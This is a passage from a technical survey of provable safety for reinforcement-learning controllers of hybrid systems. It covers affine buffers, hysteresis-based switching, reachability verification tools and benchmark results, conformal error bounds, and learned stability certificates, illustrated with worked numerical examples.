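$$\ddot y \le -2\varepsilon - \beta \dot y.$$

The same averaging argument gives $\ddot y \le -\beta\dot y$ throughout the buffer. The sum $\dot y + \beta y$ therefore never increases, and a state that enters below the sloping edge stays below it. The remaining distance to the limit shrinks no faster than $e^{-\beta t}$, so it never reaches zero.

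This rule requires a buffer longer than the vehicle's stopping distance. The vehicle that can brake at 1 m/s² and approaches a wall at 2 m/s can stop in 2 metres under full braking. Under the rule, the required braking is hardest at the buffer's entrance, at a rate of $\dot y_{\max}^2/(y_{\max}-y_{\min})$, so the buffer must be 4 metres long even if $\varepsilon$ is zero.

For the pole, the new buffer runs from 0.1 to 0.2 radians and allows entry speeds up to 1 rad/s. It has 12 corners, and sampling gave $\varepsilon = 0.53$. At the fastest corner, the policy must slow the pole by at least 11.06 rad/s². In the simulations, no pole that entered the buffer under the new policy passed 0.2 radians, while some did under ordinary PPO. The proof doesn't apply if the pole enters faster than 1 rad/s or the cart leaves the range of positions and speeds for which the team built the buffer.

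The other example is a space shuttle that lands by changing the angle of its nose to the airflow. The shuttle's equations are not linear in this angle, so the usual quadratic program for barrier functions does not apply directly. The buffer covers the last 15 metres of height and descent rates of up to 30 m/s. Inside it, the descent rate in metres per second stays below twice the height in metres, so it falls to the target of 1.8 m/s before the shuttle is down to 0.9 metres. In the simulations shown, every shuttle that entered the buffer under the new policy reached conditions for a soft landing, whereas the baseline policy crashed.

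Some of these shuttles start out descending at about 60 m/s, so the unrestricted part of the policy must slow them before the guarantee applies. The fastest corner requires an upward acceleration of about six times gravity. A more realistic design would need a taller buffer or a slower entry.

### A second region before the reset

The proof for POLICEd RL assumes that $Cx$ changes continuously, but a reset can make the state jump over the buffer. *Learning Control Policies to Provably Satisfy Hard Affine Constraints* (Shrivastava, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to black-box hybrid systems. It keeps the repulsive region near the constraint boundary and adds a second one before the reset, which keeps the system out of states that the reset would send over the limit. The paper derives sufficient conditions for safety, assuming the reset map is affine.

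An affine reset helps because it turns an affine limit after the event into an affine limit before it. If the reset is $x^+ = Rx + b$, then

$$Cx^+ \le d \quad\text{exactly when}\quad CR\,x \le d - Cb.$$

The sliding mass and the paddle show what such a region could look like. The speed limit is 4 m/s and the reset is $v^+ = 0.8v + 1.5$, so the mass must hit the paddle at 3.125 m/s or less. At a distance $d$ from the paddle, let the policy keep

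$$v - 0.5\,d \le 3.125.$$

As the mass approaches, $d$ falls at the rate $v$, so the left side does not increase if the mass brakes at $0.5v$ or more. At 4 m/s, this requires braking at 2 m/s², the maximum available. The distance-dependent limit meets the ordinary speed limit 1.75 metres from the paddle, and beyond that point the first buffer is enough. The exact safe set needs only 1.56 metres, so the straight edge adds 19 centimetres. Within this region, braking at exactly $0.5v$ is an affine policy that passes the corner test, because the motion between impacts is affine and $\varepsilon$ is zero.

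Shrivastava and colleagues tested their method on a constrained pendulum and a paddle juggler, which keeps a ball bouncing. They compared it with reward shaping, which penalises violations during training, and with learned barrier functions. They report that their method produced better policies than the other methods on both systems, with no constraint violations. Both systems are much simpler than a walking robot, so the comparisons give little evidence of how the method scales.

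### How restrictive the assumptions are

The juggler satisfies the assumption about resets in the usual impact model. *Hybrid Event Shaping to Stabilize Periodic Hybrid Orbits* (2021) gives the ball's velocity after an impact as

$$\dot x_B^+ = (1+\lambda)\,\dot x_P - \lambda\,\dot x_B,$$

where $\dot x_P$ is the paddle's velocity, $\dot x_B$ the ball's velocity before the impact and $\lambda$ the coefficient of restitution. If $\lambda = 0.8$ and the ball must leave at 4 m/s or less, a ball that arrives at 3 m/s permits a paddle speed of up to 0.89 m/s. The limit on the two velocities together is affine.

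The assumption that the reset is affine usually fails for robots with joints. *A Hybrid Systems Model for Simple Manipulation and Self-Manipulation Systems* (2015) models an impact as removing the part of the velocity that would push the touching bodies into each other. This rule is linear in the velocities, but its coefficients depend on the contact geometry, which changes with the joint angles, so the reset of the whole state is not affine. A designer could restrict the second region to a small range of joint angles and bound the remaining error, as $\varepsilon$ does for the flow, but the proof would then need another margin.

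The constraint must be affine too, which allows a speed limit or the edge of a table but not a round obstacle or an energy limit. A straight boundary in front of a round obstacle would be safe but would also exclude some free space. The 2024 method enforces only one constraint, because the POLICE algorithm makes the network affine in only one region.

Bouvier and colleagues also assume deterministic dynamics, although real impacts vary. In a model of a ball on a controlled surface, *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part II)* (2020) treats the coefficient of restitution as a disturbance that can take any value in an interval. An affine reset could accommodate this uncertainty because the new velocity is also affine in the coefficient. Testing each corner at both ends of the interval would therefore cover every value in between.

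The bound $\varepsilon$ is the weakest part of the guarantee. Any value above the largest error in the buffer is valid, but the largest error in a sample is normally lower. Engineers must therefore add a margin, and the data alone do not determine how large it should be. A larger margin makes the corner test harder to pass.

Contact inside the buffer makes both problems worse. Suppose an impact changes a ball's velocity by 8 m/s within one 20-millisecond step. The samples then contain an apparent acceleration of 400 m/s² right next to states with almost none. No affine model can fit both with an error below about 200 m/s², so the test would fail for any realistic actuator. If the samples miss the impact, $\varepsilon$ looks small and the test may pass, but the guarantee is false. The regions must therefore avoid every event except those the method explicitly treats as resets.

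The affine method still has an advantage over other ways of building constraints into a network, because it needs only samples and a test at each corner. The filter layer of Yun and colleagues, for example, does not reduce the range of safe policies that the network can approximate, but it needs a model of the machine. The US National Science Foundation is funding further work at Berkeley from 2026 to 2028 under the project *Provable Enforcement of Hard Constraints in Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers for Safety-Critical CPS*. The planned work covers several constraints at once, nonlinear constraints, and hybrid or non-smooth dynamics.

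### Why a continuous policy cannot go both ways round

In another of the 2024 experiments, a point has to reach a target on the far side of a line-shaped obstacle. The line extends to the edge of the permitted area, so there is only one way round. No buffer would solve the problem caused by a free-standing obstacle, because ReLU networks are continuous functions, and a continuous policy without memory cannot steer round such an obstacle to a stable goal from every starting point.

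A point moving on a circle shows why. Let its angle be $\theta$, with the goal at $\theta = 0$, and let $u(\theta)$ be the anticlockwise velocity that the policy sets. If the point is to return to the goal after a small push, $u$ must be negative just anticlockwise of the goal and positive just clockwise of it. A continuous $u$ must therefore also change sign along the long way round the circle, so it is zero somewhere away from the goal, and a point that starts there never moves. A policy that always turned clockwise would avoid this, but a slight push past the goal would send the point round the whole circle.

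The argument for a vehicle is similar. Suppose the vehicle drives forwards at constant speed and its steering rate is limited. If it starts far to the left of an obstacle, it must pass on the left, and if it starts far to the right, it must pass on the right. Under a continuous policy, nearby starts lead to nearby paths, so if the vehicle clears the obstacle from one start, it clears it on the same side from all starts close enough. There must therefore be a start between the two groups from which the vehicle hits the obstacle.

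### How noise traps a discontinuous policy

A discontinuous policy for avoiding an obstacle can steer left from every position on one side of a decision line and right from every position on the other. With perfect measurements, this works from every starting position except possibly those on the line itself. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) shows that it can fail when measurements contain small errors. A vehicle just left of the line may measure its position as just right of it. It then steers right, crosses the line and may make the opposite error. If these errors keep alternating, the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle.

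Even arbitrarily small measurement errors can trap the vehicle near the line if they always have the worst sign. The vehicle then follows an average of the two motions, as it would under a controller that chatters along a switching surface. Random errors can also delay it. Suppose the vehicle moves sideways at 1 m/s and its measured position is off by 0.1 metres to the left or right with equal probability. Within 0.1 metres of the line, it steers at random. If it makes a new decision every 10 milliseconds, it takes one second on average to leave this band. With a decision every millisecond, it takes ten seconds, so a faster controller lengthens the delay.

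Reinforcement learning produced such policies in both of de Priester and colleagues' examples. In the first, PPO learned to move a point around a circle towards its goal by the shorter route. With an error of magnitude 0.1, a point that started opposite the goal was still near where it began after four seconds. In the second, DQN, which estimates the value of each of a few fixed actions, learned to steer a vehicle past an obstacle using five steering inputs while the vehicle moved forwards at constant speed. The vehicle passed safely when it started 0.15 to either side of the centre line, but crashed when it started on the line with the same noise.

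Gandhi, Kundu and Bhatnagar (2020), in *A reinforcement learning approach to hybrid control design*, trained policies that choose a car's gear as well as its throttle. If a policy recomputes a discrete choice, such as the gear, from each new measurement, errors near a decision line can still reverse that choice.

### One bit of memory

Hysteresis removes the trap by making each decision depend on the previous one. The controller stores a bit $q$, which is 0 for one way round and 1 for the other. It has a separate policy for each value and changes the bit only when the measured state is well past the decision line. A thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21 works the same way.

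The method of de Priester and colleagues, HyRL, has two learning stages, which are steps 1 and 6 below:

1. Train a policy on the whole state space with any suitable algorithm.
2. Find the critical points, from which the policy sends nearby states in opposite directions.
3. Split the state space into two parts that meet at these points.
4. Assign to each part the behaviour that the first policy shows there.
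5. Extend each part across the decision line by simulating its behaviour backwards in time from the critical points.
6. Train a new policy on each extended part, starting from the first policy.
7. Combine the two policies with the bit $q$, which changes when the state leaves the extended part that belongs to the current policy.

De Priester and colleagues expect the second stage to take no more training effort than the first. Each new policy starts from a trained network and has to learn only one way round, so it no longer has to approximate a jump with a continuous function.

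On the circle, the first policy changes direction at 180 degrees. Simulating backwards for half a second extends the clockwise part to 203 degrees and the anticlockwise part to 157, so the parts overlap by 47 degrees. When a point at 180 degrees is moving clockwise, a measurement would have to be wrong by more than 23 degrees to change its direction, and the noise in the experiment was less than 6 degrees. With the same noise signal, PPO stayed stuck at 180 degrees, while HyRL reached the goal for both initial values of the bit. When the point started at 162 or 198 degrees, the initial bit determined its direction.

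In the obstacle example, HyRL steered the vehicle past the obstacle from all five starts shown, including the one on the centre line. From starts 0.055 to either side of the line, the vehicle could go either way depending on the bit, so the overlap was at least 0.11 wide. De Priester and colleagues conclude that, because the overlap is wider than 0.1, the controller is robust to noise of that magnitude. This holds if the errors span 0.1 in total, but if they range from −0.1 to +0.1, the overlap must be wider than 0.2. With an overlap of 0.11, a vehicle on the centre line could measure its position as −0.1 and switch one way, then measure it as +0.1 and switch back.

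A later paper, *MultiHyRL* (de Priester, Bell and colleagues, 2024), develops hybrid reinforcement learning for obstacle avoidance under adversarial attacks on the observations. An attacker could choose exactly the errors that keep a memoryless policy on its decision line, so the worst case becomes realistic.

Hysteresis protects a decision from small errors, but it does not guarantee that the machine satisfies its constraints. Both new policies are ordinary networks that learn from rewards, so either could still hit the obstacle after choosing a side. The overlap also has to end early enough. Suppose a vehicle moves forwards and sideways at up to 1 m/s each, and the obstacle extends 0.5 metres to either side of the centre line. When the vehicle is 0.6 metres away, it can still pass on either side from a band 0.2 metres wide. At 0.5 metres the band has vanished, and any closer, a vehicle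 on the centre line will crash whichever side it has chosen.

The two structures can be combined when the machine's own state does not jump at a switch. If both policies are affine in the same buffer and both pass the corner test, the state cannot cross that buffer, whatever the bit's value and whenever it changes. The bit would then keep the vehicle from hesitating in front of the obstacle, and the buffer would keep it from hitting the obstacle, provided that the obstacle fits behind an affine limit and $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

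## Verifying a trained network in the loop with a hybrid plant

Affine buffers and hysteresis restrict a policy's structure before training. Engineers who already have an ordinary trained network can instead check it in a hybrid model of the machine it controls (the plant). From a set of starting states, a program computes sets that enclose every trajectory up to a time limit. If these sets contain no unsafe state, the modelled system is safe from every starting state up to that limit. If they do contain one, the network may be unsafe or the enclosure may be too loose, and the result is "unknown" until someone finds an actual unsafe trajectory.

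Verifying a trained network in the loop works forward, using only the inputs that the network produces, whereas the game-based computation of safe sets works backward and looks for the best available control. The verification has to include the plant, because bounds on the network's outputs alone don't determine which states the plant will reach.

### One control cycle

The controller reads the state at each tick of its clock and holds its input until the next. For each cycle, the program has to:

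1. bound the network's outputs over the current set of states;
2. propagate the set through the flow for every input within those bounds;
3. intersect the result with any guard it touches;
4. apply the reset map to the intersection and continue the flow to the next tick.

Suppose a network brakes the sliding mass, which must stay below 4 m/s, and decides every 0.1 seconds. The current set contains distances of 0.30 to 0.32 metres from the paddle and speeds of 3.0 to 3.1 m/s. Over this set, the network brakes at 0.5 to 0.7 m/s², so the mass would take 98 to 108 milliseconds to reach the paddle. At the next decision, some trajectories have hit the paddle and are moving away at up to 3.94 m/s, while others are still up to 2.4 centimetres short of it. All are safe so far, but the set now has two separate parts.

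### How the enclosure grows

The program can store only simple shapes, so each enclosure includes some states that the system cannot reach. The next cycle starts from these states too.

Suppose a vehicle's speed is between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s, and the network sets a deceleration of half the speed, which the vehicle holds for one second. The new speed is half the old one, between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s. A program that stores only ranges, here a speed of 1.8 to 2.2 m/s and a deceleration of 0.9 to 1.1 m/s², loses the information that higher speeds come with stronger braking. It therefore computes a new speed range of 0.7 to 1.3 m/s. The width of the true range halves in every cycle, but the computed width grows by half and reaches 23 m/s after ten cycles. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* identifies this loss of dependency in each control cycle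 as the reason simple combinations of plant and network tools soon give useless results.

Taylor models keep much of this information by representing each quantity as a polynomial in the initial uncertainty plus an interval that bounds the error. With $s$ between −1 and 1, the speed above is $2 + 0.2s$ and the deceleration is $1 + 0.1s$, so the new speed is exactly $1 + 0.1s$. For a nonlinear network, the error interval is nonzero and usually grows from cycle to cycle.

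### Sets that straddle a guard

When a set straddles a guard, the program has to follow both parts. In the example, it must bound the network's outputs separately for a mass approaching the paddle and one leaving it. The number of branches doubles each time every branch straddles another guard, so ten such events give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ branches.

Merging branches limits their number but adds states that no branch contains. In the example, a single box around the two parts would include a mass at rest against the paddle. Merging one cycle later is better, because by then the remaining trajectories have also hit the paddle and the two parts are similar. Waiting doesn't help with a grazing contact, because some trajectories never reach the guard. The merged box then stays large, grows further in later cycles, and becomes more likely to straddle the next guard.

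Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, merge branches whose reachable sets overlap. Merging makes each enclosure less precise but lets them verify systems that previously produced too many branches.

The network can add branches to those of the plant, because a ReLU unit has two cases to consider when its possible inputs include both signs. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) represents both cases exactly in one set, whose complexity grows with the number of such units. To limit this growth, the method can replace the graph of a unit's ReLU function with a triangle that contains it. If the inputs range from −1 to 1, for example, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0.

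### Verisig

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, avoid a separate tool for the network by turning it into a hybrid system. They use the fact that the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ solves a simple differential equation. For a fixed input $x$, let $g(t) = \sigma(tx)$. Then

$$\dot g = x\,g\,(1-g), \qquad g(0) = 0.5, \qquad g(1) = \sigma(x).$$

Following this flow for one unit of artificial time therefore gives the neuron's output. Each layer of the network becomes a mode, and the guard is $t = 1$. The reset computes the weighted sums for the next layer, sets every $g$ back to 0.5 and restarts the clock. A network with $N$ neurons per layer needs about $2N$ continuous variables. The program combines this system with the plant and passes the result to Flow\*, a tool that uses Taylor models to enclose the trajectories of hybrid systems.

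The Verisig team tested their tool on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. The plant is hybrid because the car changes mode when it reaches the limits on its position or speed. The team tried to prove that the car always reaches the top with a reward of at least 90. They divided the starting positions into 13 intervals and proved the property for 12 of them, in about three hours altogether. Intervals at both ends of the range took longest because the car could reach its leftmost position from them, which made the computation branch. The proof failed for the last interval, and a simulation from its edge gave a reward of only 88, so the controller does violate the property there.

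A harder test used a small racing car that steers through hallways by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser rays. Near a corner, a ray may hit any of up to four walls, and each has its own formula for the measured distance. If the car's position is uncertain, the verifier may have to follow a separate path for each wall a ray could hit, so the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of rays. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) found in *Case Study* that Verisig could handle about 40 rays, while a full scan has 1,081. The network took only about 10% of the computing time, and the car and its sensor model took most of the rest.

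*Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, passes Taylor models directly through each neuron and no longer simulates artificial time. It approximates the sigmoid with a short polynomial and a proven error bound. Before each layer, it also rotates the set so that a box fits it more tightly. When the error interval exceeds 1% of the set's range, it replaces the set with a slightly larger one that the polynomial represents fully, with no error interval. These changes cut the computing time for a racing car with 21 rays from over 14 hours to about one hour on one core. A later tool, *POLAR-Express* (2023), was faster and gave tighter enclosures than six competitors on its own benchmarks.

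### The 2026 competition

The ARCH workshop runs a yearly comparison of verification tools on shared benchmarks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of four tools on 12 systems with neural network controllers. The table gives the time that three of the tools needed to prove the required property on some of them:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
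|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| The same robot, trained for robustness | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Pole on a cart | 227 s, smaller starting set | not proved | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | not proved | not proved | not proved |

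For the obstacle-avoiding robot, how the network was trained affected verification more than the choice of tool did. The robust network was trained on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard network.

The pole on a cart is hard to verify because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 cycles. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its size in each of four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. In the docking task, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. JuliaReach could prove the property for starting velocities up to half the required size.

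None of the 12 plants has an impact or a reset of its physical state. The controller's clock causes jumps, but at known times, so no reachable set mixes states from before and after a jump. The closest thing to a mode switch is in VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that selects one of nine networks according to its previous advice to the pilot. CORA and JuliaReach both needed custom code for it.

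The specification for VerticalCAS covers every acceleration the pilot may choose. The pilot has up to three options each second, so there are up to 59,049 sequences over ten seconds. The competition lets tools fix the pilot's choice in advance instead of checking every sequence. When the pilot always took the middle value, three tools proved safety for two of the four initial climb rates and found violations for the other two, each in less than half a second. The violations are real because a pilot could make those choices, but the proofs don't cover other choices.

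Even the assumed timing of control updates can change a verdict. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates the control input continuously. Under this assumption, a pendulum controller violates its specification, although the other three tools proved it correct with updates every 0.05 seconds.

All the networks in the competition have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The benchmarks and nearly all the verdicts were the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some benchmarks. The results therefore show steady progress on smooth plants but provide almost no evidence about networks that control machines with impacts.

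### Conformal prediction

An enclosure needs a model of everything in the loop, and nobody has an exact model of what a camera will record. Conformal prediction can bound the resulting errors from data. Suppose engineers measure one error in each of $N$ test runs and sort the results. To allow a failure probability $\alpha$, they take as their bound the error in position

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

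With 199 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is the 190th smallest error. A new run's error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it lies within the bound with probability at least 95%.

The proof requires the old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. The proof does not assume smoothness, so it still holds when the plant jumps. However, the 95% is an average over possible sets of test runs. For a particular set of 199, the true figure typically differs from 95% by about 1.5 percentage points. Engineers test shields with a binomial bound, which instead applies, at a stated confidence, to the particular controller they tested.

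Errors at successive times in the same run are not exchangeable. One remedy is to divide $\alpha$ among the time steps. For 100 steps and $\alpha = 0.05$, each step may fail with probability 0.0005, and at least 1,999 runs are needed for any bound. Another is to record only the largest error in each run, which requires only 19 runs, but a single large error then determines the bound for the whole run.

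Impacts make this worse. Predicting a bounce slightly too early makes the predicted and actual velocities differ greatly for a moment, like those of two balls that land at slightly different times. That moment alone could determine the bound for the whole run, and the bound would be correct but of little use for proving safety.

Geng and colleagues obtain tighter bounds on perception error by letting them depend on the state, since a camera image may blur at high speed, for example. They divide the state space into regions and compute a separate error bound for each. A reachability program then treats the error as a disturbance within these bounds. Each region adds a mode, which is one reason they must merge branches. They tested this on Mountain Car with camera images and on a small racing car with LiDAR. The reachable sets were much smaller than with bounds that depend only on time. The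 guarantee holds with a chosen probability over random starts and perception errors, provided the plant and controller models are exact.

The guarantee also requires the deployed system to produce errors from the same distribution as in testing. If the probability of any event may differ by up to 10 percentage points between testing and deployment, a 95% guarantee falls to 85%. The original test data cannot show how large this difference is.

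In the racing-car experiments, Ivanov and colleagues ran their controllers on a real car in a hallway. About 90% of runs were safe when the hallway's reflective surfaces were covered. The car crashed more often when they were uncovered, because reflected rays gave wrong distances. The proofs had assumed that every ray returns the true distance to a wall. An error bound calibrated in the covered hallway would probably have been too small for the uncovered one.

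### Monitors that predict a violation

Full reachability analysis is often too slow to run between two control decisions. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) refers to a faster alternative, neural predictive monitoring, in which a second network estimates whether a violation lies ahead. Engineers first generate many states and use a simulator or reachability tool to label each one by whether it leads to a violation within a fixed time. They then train the second network to predict these labels, and at run time each prediction takes only one pass through the network.

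Conformal prediction can set the alarm threshold for a monitor. Engineers should calibrate the threshold on dangerous states alone, because if 1% of states lead to a violation, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. With 199 dangerous states, a threshold that triggers an alarm for at least 190 of them limits the chance of missing a new dangerous state to 5%, if the new state comes from the same distribution.

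States on a real trajectory may not satisfy that condition. A policy that drives close to the limit visits more of the borderline states that are hardest for the monitor to classify, and misses are likely to occur in succession. States near a grazing contact are also hard for a smooth monitor to classify, because neighbouring states may have opposite labels. If the machine's brakes weaken after training, the labels become wrong, but the monitor's output does not change unless the brakes affect its inputs.

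### Certificates checked at finitely many states

A certificate can cover an unlimited time without following any trajectories. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) learn one for systems with random disturbances. The certificate is a non-negative function $V$ that is at most 1 at every starting state and at least $1/(1-p)$ at every unsafe state, where $p$ is the required probability of reaching the target while avoiding unsafe states. At every state outside the target where $V$ is at most $1/(1-p)$, $V$ must fall on average by at least a fixed amount in the next step.

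For $p = 0.99$, $V$ would have to reach 100 before the system could become unsafe. A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 or less and never rises on average reaches 100 with probability at most 1%. The system therefore has at least a 99% chance of reaching its target without a violation. The designer must specify the distribution of the disturbances, and if the real ones are larger, $V$ may rise on average and the bound no longer holds.

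The method also assumes Lipschitz continuous dynamics, which again excludes the bouncing ball. The probability argument would still hold with jumps, but checking the condition on $V$ at finitely many states would not be enough to prove it for all states.

Montenegro, Leudo and Sanfelice, in *Data-Driven Stability and Optimality Certificates for Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, deal with jumps by checking the flow and the resets separately. At the University of California, Santa Cruz, they train a network $\hat V$ that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Their samples form a grid in which every relevant state lies within $\varepsilon$ of a sample. At these samples, training enforces

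$$\nabla \hat V(x)^\top f \le -\tau_C \ \text{ during flow}, \qquad \hat V(g) - \hat V(x) \le -\tau_D \ \text{ at jumps},$$

for every velocity $f$ and every state $g$ after a jump that the model allows. As with learned barrier functions, the margins extend these conditions to the states between the samples. The flow margin $\tau_C$ must exceed $L_C\varepsilon$, where $L_C$ is the most that the left side of the flow condition can change per unit of distance, and the jump margin has a similar minimum.

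Here a convex optimisation problem gives a proven bound on the network's slope, whereas the barrier experiments estimated slopes at the samples. The flow map must be Lipschitz on the flow set and the reset map on the jump set. A reset may still send the state far away, because the proof does not involve comparing a state that jumps with a neighbour that flows. The proof needs no test distribution, since the grid covers the whole region, but it requires known flow and reset maps, and the number of samples again grows rapidly with dimension.

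The paper's mechanical example is a robot hand that touches a surface at position 0 and should settle at position 1. The flow margin is 0.037, above the 0.022 required by the proof, and the jump margin is 0.049, above the required 0.016. But the sampled region, as the paper defines it, is an ellipse centred at position 1 that extends at most 1 unit to either side. It can touch position 0 only at zero velocity, while an impact in this model requires a positive minimum speed. The region therefore contains no impacts, and the example does not test the jump condition.

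Another example does include jumps, which reset the controller once per second. There, Montenegro and colleagues require $\hat V$ to fall at least as fast as the system accumulates cost, so its initial value is an upper bound on the total cost. Computing this bound requires no simulation.

These certificates concern stability and cost, but the stability certificate can also support a safety claim. $\hat V$ always decreases outside a small neighbourhood of the target, so a trajectory cannot leave a region where $\hat V$ is below a suitable level. If that region lies inside the constraint set, a system that starts there remains safe.

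The margins also give some protection if the real machine differs from the model. In the robot-hand example, the flow margin exceeds the required value by 0.015. The flow condition therefore still holds if the error in the modelled velocity is no larger than 0.015 divided by the steepest slope of $\hat V$. Errors in the reset map reduce the jump margin in the same way. The margins don't cover an impact that the model omits, because the program never compares $\hat V$ before and after it.
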